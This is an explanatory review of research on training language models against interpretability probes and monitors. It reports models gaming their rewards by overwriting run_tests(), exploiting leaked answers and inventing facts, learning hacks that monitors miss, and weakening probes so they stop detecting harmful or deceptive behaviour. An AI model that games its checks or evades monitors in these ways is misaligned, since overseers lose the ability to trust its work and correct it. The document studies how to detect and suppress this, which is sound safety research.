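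Consistent with this, the researchers later found that new linear probes fitted to the trained models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, about the same as the 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. They needed no new labels to refit the probes, since they could run the trained models over the old labelled texts. Reusing those texts would be less reliable if a model's remaining misbehaviour no longer resembled the old examples.

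The method also worked for honesty. The test measured whether Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, gave answers under pressure that contradicted beliefs it had stated earlier. The loss combined probes from 16 of the model's layers. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes per layer. Unlike Wehner and Fritz's ensemble, this set imposed a separate penalty for each probe, so a low score on one couldn't offset a high score on another.

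### Why deleting a direction from the gradient fails

A developer worried that a penalty could push activations the wrong way might instead leave the loss unchanged and prevent training from strengthening the concept. For a gradient g and a unit concept direction v, this means replacing g with g − ⟨g, v⟩v. The new gradient has no component along v, so the update no longer pushes the activations in that direction.

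Goodfire says that adding a probe's score to the loss fails in its example of maths answers written in pirate speech, because it works against gradient descent. The training text is still full of pirate speech, and the loss can't fall far unless the model learns to predict it. The model can still use every direction except the probe's direction, v, so it learns to represent pirate speech along others.

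Fel and colleagues' simplified linear network, in which a concept grows back in proportion to its correlation with the remaining error, shows how this happens. The network has two layers and predicts an outcome from several useful features and one unwanted one. The researchers removed the unwanted feature's direction from the activations between the layers, a form of concept ablation that also removes the direction from the gradient flowing back. The network's predictions now lack the unwanted feature's contribution, so the error δ becomes correlated with the feature x. Under gradient descent, the first layer's weights for x change at the rate

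−r · E[δx],

where r is the part of the output layer's weights that survived the removal and E is the average over the data. Neither factor depends on the old representation of x. However thoroughly the developer deleted it, a new one starts to grow at the first training step.

The new representation of x also grows along r, the direction that the output layer already uses to read the useful features, so it gets mixed up with them. In a small nonlinear network, the best possible accuracy was 79% with the unwanted feature and 61% without it. Letting the feature grow back and then deleting it again reduced accuracy to between 42% and 56%, because the second deletion also removed some useful information. Deleting it every 20 steps eventually led the network to use the feature in a form that linear probes could barely read, although a nonlinear probe still could.

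The regrowth takes time, so short training runs may still help. In the linear case, if the useful features largely predict the unwanted one, the network first compensates by relying more on the useful features. Stopping at that point leaves the network less dependent on the unwanted feature and slightly less accurate. If training runs to the end, that dependence returns to its original level.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, manipulated gradients in a real language model while fine-tuning it on answers with an "evil" persona. Forcing the gradient to point towards or away from the persona's direction changed how much of the persona the model acquired, so the gradient's component along that direction matters. But removing this component only weakened a defence that added a steering vector during training, and it left a prompt-based defence intact. Controlling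 the gradient along one direction therefore doesn't control everything the model learns about a trait.

The outcome can be better when the task doesn't require the concept. Fel and colleagues studied preference training on Olmo 3's data, which makes models more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects. A language model judge found signs of this sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the replies, so there was little to filter out. The researchers penalised the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction rather than a probe's score. For each reply, they multiplied how far the activations lay along the direction by how strongly the preference between replies would respond to a change along it. They then squared the result and added it to the loss.

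Sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, and the 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its gains on benchmarks. The AUC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe still scored perfectly. One possible reason for the contrast with pirate speech is that a model can learn to prefer the better replies without becoming sycophantic, but can't learn to predict pirate speech without learning it. But two other ways of measuring reliance didn't work in this setting, so the result depends on the form of the penalty as well as on the task.

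### The price and the outcomes

Most of the extra compute goes into keeping the probe up to date, because the developer has to run the changing model over labelled texts throughout training.

The models mostly kept their general ability. In the toxicity experiments, the penalty did not affect how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. Libon and colleagues report little loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but they picked checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance, so the small loss partly reflects that selection.

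Side effects on the answers were more serious. The penalty specifies what the model should avoid but gives no example of a good reply. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request instead, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many replies, particularly from Mistral, were garbled. After the honesty training, by contrast, answers stayed coherent and relevant.

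The largest drawback is that the original probe becomes less accurate. In Fel and colleagues' rerun of the harmfulness training, its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers kept updating the copy used in the loss. To isolate the cause, they added a penalty with gradients through the original probe to a training setup that read only a frozen copy of the model. This change alone lowered the probe's AUC on both models, to 0.67 for Mistral (it had been 0.82) and to 0.74 for Llama (it had been 0.84). After 400 updates of the full method on Mistral, the original probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. The title of Libon and colleagues' paper is therefore accurate only for someone who refits the probe.

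Two of the three possible outcomes occurred. After the supervised toxicity training and after training against frozen harmfulness probes, the unwanted behaviour remained and a refitted probe could still find it. With updated probes, harmful answers and lies became less common but didn't disappear. The behaviour almost disappeared in the arithmetic puzzle with the forbidden file, where the penalty also lowered the reward for cheating. None of these language models kept a behaviour that no available probe could find, but the largest had 14 billion parameters and the longest runs lasted 1,000 updates, far short of a frontier model's training.

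## Probe scores as a reward in reinforcement learning

A developer can also keep the probe out of the loss and use it to grade finished attempts. The model writes several attempts at a prompt, the probe scores each one, and the reward becomes

reward = task reward − λ × probe score,

with a plus sign if the probe detects something desirable. Whereas a penalty in the loss gives the weights the exact direction that the probe reads, a reward is one number for a whole attempt and contains no information about which activations produced it.

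The model learns only from differences between attempts, so the scores have to vary. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used a probe to reward a model for generating good training tasks, found that a probe can classify held-out examples well and still give nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes. The unwanted behaviour also has to show up in individual attempts. In the preference training on Olmo 3's data, where hardly any single reply looked sycophantic, Fel and colleagues found that reward shaping did little more than a lower learning rate would have.

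### Does removing the gradient make evasion harder?

Nanda worries less about this version but accepted, in the comments under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that it could still break the probe. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argued more fully for removing the gradient in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. McGrath said that passing gradients through the probe makes evasion almost trivial. Without them, the model has to come across an evasive attempt by chance, and the reward then provides only that attempt's score.

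The commenter who expected reinforcement learning to spread evasion to other probes gave no mechanism, but here is a possible one. A gradient through one probe can lower its score with a small shift along v, which barely affects a probe that reads a different direction. Reinforcement learning, however, strengthens whole ways of answering. If a way of reasoning about a cheat scores low because the model represents the cheating less strongly overall, other probes for cheating may miss the cheat too.

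The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Fel and colleagues' runs favour Nanda's view, but in early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models learned to evade some simpler probes during reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a result relevant to the commenter's worry about other probes. After reinforcement learning, a refitted probe for the task's own domain still separated hacked code from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. This could reflect a broad loss of readability, or only that general deception probes are poorly suited to detecting cheating in code.

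Nanda also drew a safety lesson from the comparison of reward models to probes, noting that developers have trained against reward models for years and "nothing really bad happened to interpretability". But a reward model is normally a separate network whose activations the model in training can't alter. The precedent therefore mostly supports putting the probe on a separate model, and is little evidence about the safety of a probe that reads the model being trained.

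### Reading a frozen copy

Goodfire's main safeguard follows the same logic by having the probe read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward by shifting its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* adopted this design for the same reason. The model in training can still find text that misleads the copy, and the developer has to keep a second model in memory and run it over every attempt.

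Running the probe on a frozen copy also has a less obvious drawback. The probe measures what the original model represents when it reads a text, which may differ from what the trained model represented while writing it. If the trained model has picked up a bad motive that leaves no trace in the text, the probe has nothing to detect. Fel and colleagues treat a frozen copy as one kind of reader, alongside reward models and text monitors, and it does resemble those more than it resembles a probe on the changing model. This hardly matters for false claims or overwritten tests, where the evidence is in the text, but for hidden aims it removes much of the reason for reading internals.

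When the behaviour is visible, the safer design can also be more effective. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment but took the reward from a fixed difference-of-means direction on a frozen copy of the model. At the same level of general ability, this produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did, and it preserved monitoring better. It also produced the extra refusals of harmless requests described earlier, so the probe's mistakes about what counts as harmful still affected the trained models.

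### Teaching a model to correct its own false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, the most detailed test of the frozen-copy design, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google, to retract or correct hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are a natural target for a probe because checking them takes a lot of resources.

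To get labels, the researchers first had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 factual questions in fields such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted nearly 5 million checkable claims and checked each one twice using web search. The researchers kept a verdict only if the two checks agreed. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which 15 were unsupported. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

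From these labels the researchers fitted four probes, all on the original model's activations. Each round of training then went as follows.

1. **Locate the claims.** Gemma answers a batch of questions, and the frozen copy processes the answers. A localisation probe marks which words belong to the same factual claim.
2. **Classify them.** A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false and flags those at 0.7 or above.
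3. **Respond.** In a separate context, the model in training writes 32 short responses to each flagged claim. Each response maintains the claim, retracts it or corrects it.
4. **Score the responses.** One probe grades retractions and another grades corrections, again on the frozen copy's activations. Each estimates the probability that the response dealt with the error properly.
5. **Update.** Training compares each response's reward with the average of its group and makes the better ones more probable.

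The reward depended on both the probes and the frozen copy's verdict as an ordinary text judge, a role it also served. An illegible response got −0.2 regardless of its probe score, and a vague one got 0. For the rest, the researchers limited the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95 and multiplied it by 0.65 for retractions, so a perfect correction earned 0.95 and a perfect retraction about 0.62. These rules make it harder to earn a high reward with strange text that happens to score well on a probe.

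Retracting is still much easier than correcting, since it requires no knowledge of the right answer, and an accurate probe doesn't prevent a model from taking the easier route if the reward allows it. To stop the model from relying on retractions, the researchers subtracted an adjustable penalty, λ, from the score of each one. After each round, λ changed by 0.2 × (r − 0.4), where r was the share of responses that were retractions, so the reward for retracting fell whenever that share was above 40%. After 60 updates, the model properly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed under 3% of them. By update 96, correct retractions had fallen to about 21% and fixes had risen to about 10%.

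Goodfire's accompanying post, *Features as Rewards*, suggests some reasons why a model might need a signal from its own activations to recognize its errors. A model needs to be able to make things up to write fiction, earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, and whatever checks facts inside the network may be poorly connected to what it writes. Prasad and colleagues' comparison with self-grading supports the general idea. For each flagged claim, they generated 256 responses from the untrained model and selected one. The responses selected by the probes properly handled about 34% of the false claims caught, compared with about 22% when Gemma rated its own responses in words. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made it hallucinate more.

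### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline 58% drop in hallucinations is for the trained model working together with the probes. When the probes flag a claim during an answer, the model writes 32 responses. The system finds the most common type of action among them and picks the response of that type with the highest probe score. It inserts this response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

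The table breaks down the fall, using averages over the paper's three runs. The last row shows the false claims that the model resolved, by retracting or fixing them, minus the true claims that it wrongly withdrew or changed.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 points |
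| The same, not counting errors that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the trained model used without the probes. They are also the most interesting for shaping training, because the reward graded only the short responses to flagged claims, not the original answers, yet some of what the model learned carried over to its ordinary writing. Its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so the model didn't get this result by saying less.

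The 35 points come from the effect of a correction on the text that follows it. An early correction stops later claims from building on the error, and having its own corrections in context seems to make the model more careful. Much of this effect needs no training, since Goodfire reports that the untrained model gets a 24.9% reduction from the same arrangement. Counting the errors it resolves, the untrained model with probes reaches a total reduction of about 31%, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the 58%.

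The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on the data they had used to fit the reward probes. The fine-tuned model hallucinated 39% less when corrections were placed in its answers, but as much as before without them. They evaluated only one such run, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning improved ordinary answers because the model practised on its own attempts, not simply because it saw examples of good corrections.

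### Costs and side effects

Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,818, for 12.4 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the same job, based on 32,768 responses per update and $35 per thousand searches. Goodfire's post gives a lower figure for its own method, roughly $2,500 for 360 updates. The Gemini estimate counts only search fees, but it also doesn't account for the possibility that a more accurate grader would need fewer updates.

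Neither figure includes the cost of the labels used to fit the probes. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, twice each, and then graded about 660,000 responses, which would cost nearly $60,000 at the same price per request. Including this cost, the saving is a factor of about five or six for a single run, and approaches ninety only if a developer reuses the probes many times. This favours frozen probes, since a probe that needs new labels as the model changes would lose much of its price advantage.

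Training caused little measured loss of general ability. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest fall was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the other nine scores stayed within about a point of the original. But the original model scored only 23.3 with the test software on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8, and there were large gaps on some other tests too. Prasad and colleagues suspect differences in prompting and in how the software extracts answers. If the software failed to recognise many correct answers, it could also have missed a real loss in ability.

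After training, the model stood by practically none of the true claims that the detection probes wrongly flagged, which number about one per answer. Before training, it stood by between 29% and 44% of them. This is probably because the reward rules gave positive rewards only to corrections and retractions, so the model learned to treat every flag as right. The 13 points in the table already account for this side effect, but a user who asks about a true claim would still see the model back away from it.

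In about 3% of answers, a bad correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote in a correction that it wasn't familiar with any such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. The researchers expect a stronger model, trained with corrections already in its answers, to avoid this.

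### How much the monitoring results show

With one response per claim, the trained model dealt properly with about 52% of the false claims that the probes caught, according to Gemini's grading, compared with 17% for the untrained model. This is good evidence that the rising reward reflected better behaviour, because Gemini could look up the facts and its grades were never used directly in training. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so any systematic mistakes in those labels could have affected both the reward and the test. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

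Training did almost no harm to the two detection probes. Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activations with the original cutoff of 0.7. With corrections placed in the answers, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.56, meaning that 85% of flagged claims were false and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. Without the corrections, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61. Recall on the untrained model works out at 0.62, so the probes were already missing more than a third of false claims before training.

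Training put little pressure on the detection probes, though. They were used to select which claims the model had to respond to, and no response earned a higher reward by lowering their scores. The fact that they still worked after training shows that this kind of training can leave nearby probes intact, and because the cutoff stayed the same, it also rules out a large shift in their scores. It doesn't show what happens to a probe whose score the model is rewarded for changing.

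That applies to the two reward probes, which the researchers tested by choosing the best of 32 responses. They ran the probes once on the frozen copy's activations and once on the trained model's. The paper says the test used one seed (a single training run), although its full results list three. In both cases the chosen responses dealt properly with about 55% of the false claims caught. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the representations are more stable than people might fear. It also means a developer can discard the frozen copy after training.

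But the test can barely detect a broken probe. The trained model already succeeded 52% of the time with a single response, so a reward probe that had stopped working might have lowered the result by only about three points. The rate of complete corrections is a slightly better test. It rose from about 17% with one response to 23% with the best of 32, whichever model the probes read, though part of that rise may come from the majority vote on which action to take. Like AUC, the test depends only on how a probe ranks responses, so it would miss a drift in scores that made a fixed cutoff useless.

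The trained model may also have changed too little to put the probes at risk. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left out several models trained by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to those of the models they started from, so they couldn't show whether a probe still works after a model changes. Prasad and colleagues didn't report that comparison, but they found that the trained model's predictions on ordinary answers had diverged by a small amount, averaging between 0.013 and 0.019 per token. The reward probes are applied to the model's responses to flagged claims, which changed much more, so the objection that the model barely changed is weaker there.

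The training was still substantial, with nearly 12 million graded responses over 360 updates. The paper says the frozen copy worked because learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but that it is "plausible that with further optimization this changes". In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it subverted the probe. That is mildly encouraging, but it also means nobody has seen whether a model that stays coherent under longer training would learn to evade the probe.

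Goodfire itself recommends caution. McGrath advised against using these methods in a frontier training run until developers can show that auditing with interpretability works at least as well afterwards. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive. Both see hallucinations as a suitable place to start because the stakes are low and the truth can be looked up.

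### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking is closer to the behaviour that auditors worry about, and Goodfire has so far presented its probes for it as detectors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) derived a concept direction from the difference of means on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

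The researchers tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three tests of agentic work and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. Their broad definition includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, so these rates aren't comparable with the share of programs that overwrite their tests. Goodfire reports that the probes detect the internal signal "quite effectively", generalize well beyond the data used to fit them, and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

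The company proposes using such alarms to pause a run or to find and repair faulty training tasks, and says it is still researching how to stop models from learning to hack. Its results therefore don't show how well these probes would keep working as part of a reward. The closest evidence is from Fel and colleagues' experiment with the forbidden file, where suppressing the cheating didn't reduce honest success and the improvement carried over to another task.

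*hacktrace* (2026) also put reward-hacking probes into the reward. It subtracted λψ from each attempt's reward, where ψ is the probe's score, and measured how much reward honest, successful attempts lost, which detection results don't show. Most of its runs used a λ of 10. If passing the tests is worth 1 point, an honest solution that the probe scores at just 0.05 then loses half its reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a penalty that is equal for every attempt in a group has no effect. But when the probe scores some honest solutions higher than others, training favours whichever style of honest code scores lowest.

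## Dropping flagged attempts compared with penalising them

A developer can drop the attempts that a probe flags before computing the update, instead of lowering their reward. Dropping them seems gentler than penalising them because the probe's score never enters the reward. It also changes existing practice only slightly, since some training pipelines already drop groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

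But the model being trained produces the attempts, so the kinds that pass the filter become more common in the next batch. Filtering therefore acts much like rewarding the attempts that pass.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a coding puzzle. Two solve it honestly, three hack it by overwriting the tests, and three fail. The probe flags two of the three hacks. Honest solutions and hacks earn 1, failures earn 0, and the penalty for a flagged attempt is 1. The push on each attempt, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean. This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which only rescales the whole group.

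With no intervention, five of the eight attempts earn a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.625 and each of the five gets an advantage of +0.375. The penalty cuts the reward for the two flagged hacks to 0, which lowers the mean to 0.375. Screening removes the two hacks, which leaves three successes among six attempts and a mean of 0.5.

| Attempt | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
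| Each honest solution | +0.375 | +0.625 | +0.5 |
| The missed hack | +0.375 | +0.625 | +0.5 |
| Each flagged hack | +0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Each failure | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| All three hacks added together | +1.125 | −0.125 | +0.5 |

As in the earlier group of 16, the penalty reinforces the missed hack as much as an honest solution, and more than doing nothing would. Screening does the same. But the penalty also discourages the hacks that the probe caught, in this case just strongly enough to outweigh the push towards the missed one. Screening drops the caught hacks from training, so the total push towards hacking is smaller than before but still positive.

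Screening is the same as one particular penalty. Let m be the mean reward of the unflagged attempts, and give every flagged attempt a reward of m instead of dropping it. The group's mean is then also m, so the flagged attempts have an advantage of zero and all the others have the same advantage as under screening. A hack that would have earned 1 is therefore penalised by 1 − m, or 0.5 in the example. The developer doesn't choose the size of this penalty. It is close to 1 while most unflagged attempts fail, and it shrinks as more of them succeed, including by hacks that the probe missed.

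A successful hack earns the highest reward available, so one that the screen misses can never have a negative advantage. Screening therefore never directly penalises hacking. Hacking can still become less common, because honest solutions are reinforced more strongly. In the example, the average reinforcement is +0.5 for an honest solution and about +0.17 for a hack.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods as baselines for their own, which confines what a model learns from flagged attempts to weights that can be removed. In six toy environments, with monitors designed to miss some kinds of hack, models trained with either baseline still hacked, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. The researchers deliberately chose settings where penalties have this result, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but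 doesn't show how often the problem would come up in practice.

### The coding benchmark

*Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, compared penalties and screening on the coding puzzles in which the model can replace the run_tests() function. Qwen3-4B trained on 992 medium and hard problems for 200 steps, with three random seeds for each method. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correctly formatted code earned 0.5. The penalty took 3 points from a flagged attempt, while screening left the attempt out of the update. With no intervention, the model learned to hack in every run. The resulting models hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but still overwrote the tests.

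The benchmark used five monitors. The ground-truth monitor ran the real tests and was always right. The researchers made two degraded versions by flipping some of its verdicts at random, which left them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth monitor was a frozen linear probe fitted to honest and hacked answers to other problems. Its AUC was 0.99 before training, and the researchers set its cutoff to flag 5% of answers that weren't hacks. The fifth was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the code by reading it.

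With the ground-truth monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both sets of models also solved more problems honestly than models trained on the same puzzles without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and could only guess at the cause. One guess was that hacking goes along with poor reasoning in general.

The probe did best as a penalty. It was right only 80% of the time during training, yet the trained models hacked on 0% of test problems, and no run produced more than three hacks in its roughly 51,000 training attempts. The degraded monitor with 90% accuracy did worse. One of its three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking. The kinds of mistakes a monitor makes also matter, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show them. The language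 model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks and gave some protection as a penalty.

The failed run with the 90% monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. Nine hacks in ten lost the 3 points and kept only the 0.5 for formatting, while the tenth earned the full 3.5. On average, a hack was worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt. The same is true of any monitor that misses some hacks, as long as the penalty only cancels the reward. Raising the penalty to 4 would bring the average down to −0.1, but honest code that the monitor wrongly flags would then lose 4 points too.

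Whether 0.8 is attractive also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a November 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, puts the value of an honest attempt at about 1.25 when the model solves 35% of problems and the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of its honest attempts. By the same formula, honesty and hacking are worth the same at a success rate of 20%, which is about where the model started. This fits the argument that training takes the easiest route, as does the follow-up's finding that easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all runs on the standard problems, compared with 60% of runs on a set where it could already solve about half.

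Screening was less reliable in the 2025 benchmark. In one of the three runs that used the probe for screening, the model learned to hack. The probe's accuracy fell early in that run, and it began flagging more than half of all attempts, so each update relied on fewer attempts and any missed hack had more influence. Suppose 200 of the 256 attempts in a batch are hacks and the probe catches 90% of them. Even if it flags no honest work, 20 of the remaining 76 attempts are hacks, and most of the others may be failures.

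Two of the three runs that used the language model for screening also learned to hack. Across all five monitors, 4 of 15 screening runs ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with 1 of 15 penalty runs. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the difference is not clear evidence that penalties work better.

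Screening did less harm to coding ability than penalising. For monitors of equal accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This makes sense because dropping a good solution by mistake only wastes it, while penalising it teaches the model to avoid whatever made it good. With both methods, models trained with more accurate monitors tended to code better.

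The benchmark also gives early, uncertain evidence about how training affects the monitors. In runs that learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose. The researchers caution that they had too few runs to conclude that the fall was related to the hacking or came from evasion. A change in the mix of attempts could also explain it. A monitor that correctly classifies 95% of honest attempts and 79% of hacks would lose 16 points of accuracy if the batch went from all honest to all hacks, even if neither the monitor nor the model's activations had changed.

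Runs that recorded activations cost about $60 each. They took around 3.5 hours on five processors, compared with 3 hours on four processors for runs without extra monitors, so they used nearly 50% more processor time. The fifth processor only recorded activations, and the researchers expected large savings from reading them while the model writes its attempts. The engineering was manageable for a small model, but the overhead was substantial.

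### Ten seeds instead of three

The follow-up repeated the coding experiments with ten seeds and 400 steps. This time, most runs with a probe or judge penalty learned to hack. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors of similar accuracy. This reverses the 2025 result for the probe and supports the view that the danger comes from systematic errors rather than random ones.

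The researchers had fitted the main probe, however, to general examples of deception, and before training it caught only about half of the hacks in this environment. They also tried a probe fitted to hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, which still suppressed hacking. The 2025 probe had the same advantage, which probably explains much of its success. This is awkward to rely on, because a developer who has hundreds of examples of a particular hack can often just close the loophole.

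Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every true hack, four of the ten runs learned to hack. They counted an attempt as a hack only if its code would fail the real tests, so an attempt that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem passed the filter and earned a full reward. Training therefore kept strengthening the habit of overwriting tests. Failed attempts to cheat also passed the filter, and removing hacks from the update did nothing to discourage them. The same thing had begun to happen in 2025, and it accounts for the 0.9% of hacks that remained then.

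The main argument for screening is its effect on the probe, which in these experiments read the model as it trained. To measure damage to the probe, the researchers scored the same text using activations from the trained model and the original. After training with penalties, the trained model's activations often gave lower scores, and the drop tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the total reward. Scores did not fall after training with screening. A likely reason is that penalising an attempt pushes the weights away from whatever produced it, including the internal state that the probe reads, while screening it out does not.

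Even a penalty that succeeds can damage the probe. In one run with a low cutoff, the probe at first flagged about 60% of attempts, although none of them were hacks. The model never learned to hack, and its answers looked normal. But when the researchers later tested the probe on known hacks, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89%. A developer who checked only the model's behaviour would have called this run a success and missed how much weaker the probe had become.

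The choice is between a method that suppresses hacking more strongly and one that keeps the probe usable. Stronger penalties reduced hacking, but when the penalty grew in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into producing useless answers. The follow-up recommends screening when the monitor is a probe, with a lower cutoff so that the filter also catches many of the borderline attempts that screening with perfect labels lets through. Screening brought no benefit for language model judges, which don't read activations.

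The researchers tried this recipe, along with easier training problems, in two other environments. In the first, the model answered medical questions and could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A simple probe penalty did not help. The full recipe lowered the rate of such answers by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. It also lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points.

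In the second environment, the reward for writing biographies gave too much weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to make facts up. The recipe reduced this by only 9 points, and screening seems to have hurt slightly. Screening can keep a probe working, but it only removes the attempts the probe flags. This probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, so most biographies with made-up facts were still used to update the model.

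### Gradient fingerprints

All of these probes use activations. GRIFT, the method introduced in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the gradient that an attempt would produce if the model trained on it. The method is based on the idea that honest work and hacking involve different internal computations, so they would change the weights in different directions even when the written reasoning looks equally sound.

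To compute a fingerprint, GRIFT first picks the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before. It attaches a small set of extra weights, φ, to each of these layers and leaves the original weights alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then computes the gradient of the usual next-token loss with respect to φ. A fixed random matrix M compresses this long list of numbers to 1,024, and the result is scaled to length 1:

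F(x, y) = M∇L(y | x; φ) / ‖M∇L(y | x; φ)‖.

Two attempts have similar fingerprints if training on them would push these extra weights in similar directions. Scaling gives every gradient the same size, so only the direction matters.

GRIFT next sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, using a standard algorithm that needs no labels. To find out which cluster contains the hacks, a strong language model standing in for a human expert examines the 16 attempts nearest the centre of each. It doesn't know what the loophole is. Every attempt then gets a score between 0 and 1 according to its squared distance from the hacking centre, d₁, and from the honest centre, d₂:

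S = 1 / (1 + exp(d₁ − d₂)).

An attempt with d₁ = 0.3 and d₂ = 0.8, for example, scores about 0.62, so it counts as a probable hack.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. In mathematics and coding, they hid a leak in the prompt. The mathematics prompts, for example, included the correct answer disguised as a problem number. A model could use the leak and still write out plausible reasoning. To find the true hacks, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still got the problem right. The third kind was multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn the reward by guessing.

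In coding and logic, GRIFT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 80%. An earlier method called TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model already has the answer, reached about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning reached about 40% in logic and 10% in coding. GRIFT had a slight advantage in this comparison because the language model that labelled its clusters was stronger than the baseline model, though it only had to label 32 examples.

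The clusters are also more mixed than these scores suggest. In coding, the labelling model judged nearly all the central examples of the honest cluster to be honest, but only 55% to 59% of the whole cluster was honest by the test with the wrong leak. The other cluster was about 9% honest, so the method could identify the more honest cluster, but a developer who kept everything in it would still keep many hacks.

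To reduce hacking, Wang and colleagues used the scores as a one-off filter. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, stopped before hacking took over, and had the model write new answers to all the training problems. They kept the correct answers, dropped those that GRIFT flagged as hacks, and fine-tuned the model on what was left, a method called rejection fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved, excluding correct answers in mathematics and coding that depended on the leak.

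| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4 | 36.5 | not applicable |
| Reinforcement learning with the leak or guessing | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| The same, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
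| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

GRIFT's selection performed best on all three tasks. Its leads over TRACE in mathematics and logic were only two or three points on test sets of 440 and 230 problems, so they could be due to chance, but its lead in coding was larger. The share of answers that were right only because of the leak fell from about 30% at the early stop to under 10% in coding, but only from 11.5% to 8.6% in mathematics.

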